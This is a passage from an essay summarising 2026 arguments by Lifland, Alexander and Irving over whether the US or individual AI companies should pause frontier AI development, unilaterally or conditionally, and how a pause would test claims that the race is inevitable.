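Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project disputes the belief. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless,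 he would resume as slowly as he could without losing. He doesn't assume a deal would succeed, but he thinks the chance is worth testing before anyone calls a pause infeasible.

Safety researchers disagree about whether one company should run such a test alone. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) opposes the idea that companies worried about safety must stop unilaterally, and that their employees should quit, even if they expect the race to continue without them. He wants such companies to stay ahead, then use their lead to do safety research just before anyone builds superintelligence. This version of the participation argument specifies when to stop, and it depends on a company's leaders recognising that moment and being willing to act on it.

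Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that a company could pause conditionally. It would halt its training runs, move people to safety research and products, and start again if nobody else stopped. Irving also warns that promising to pause only once others do is not necessarily easier than pausing first, because a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies seldom do. His plan would also test the inevitability claim. If a leading lab stopped for three months and its rivals didn't slow down at all, its staff would have much better grounds for saying that the work goes on without them. If some rivals slowed down too, the staff would need another reason to start again.
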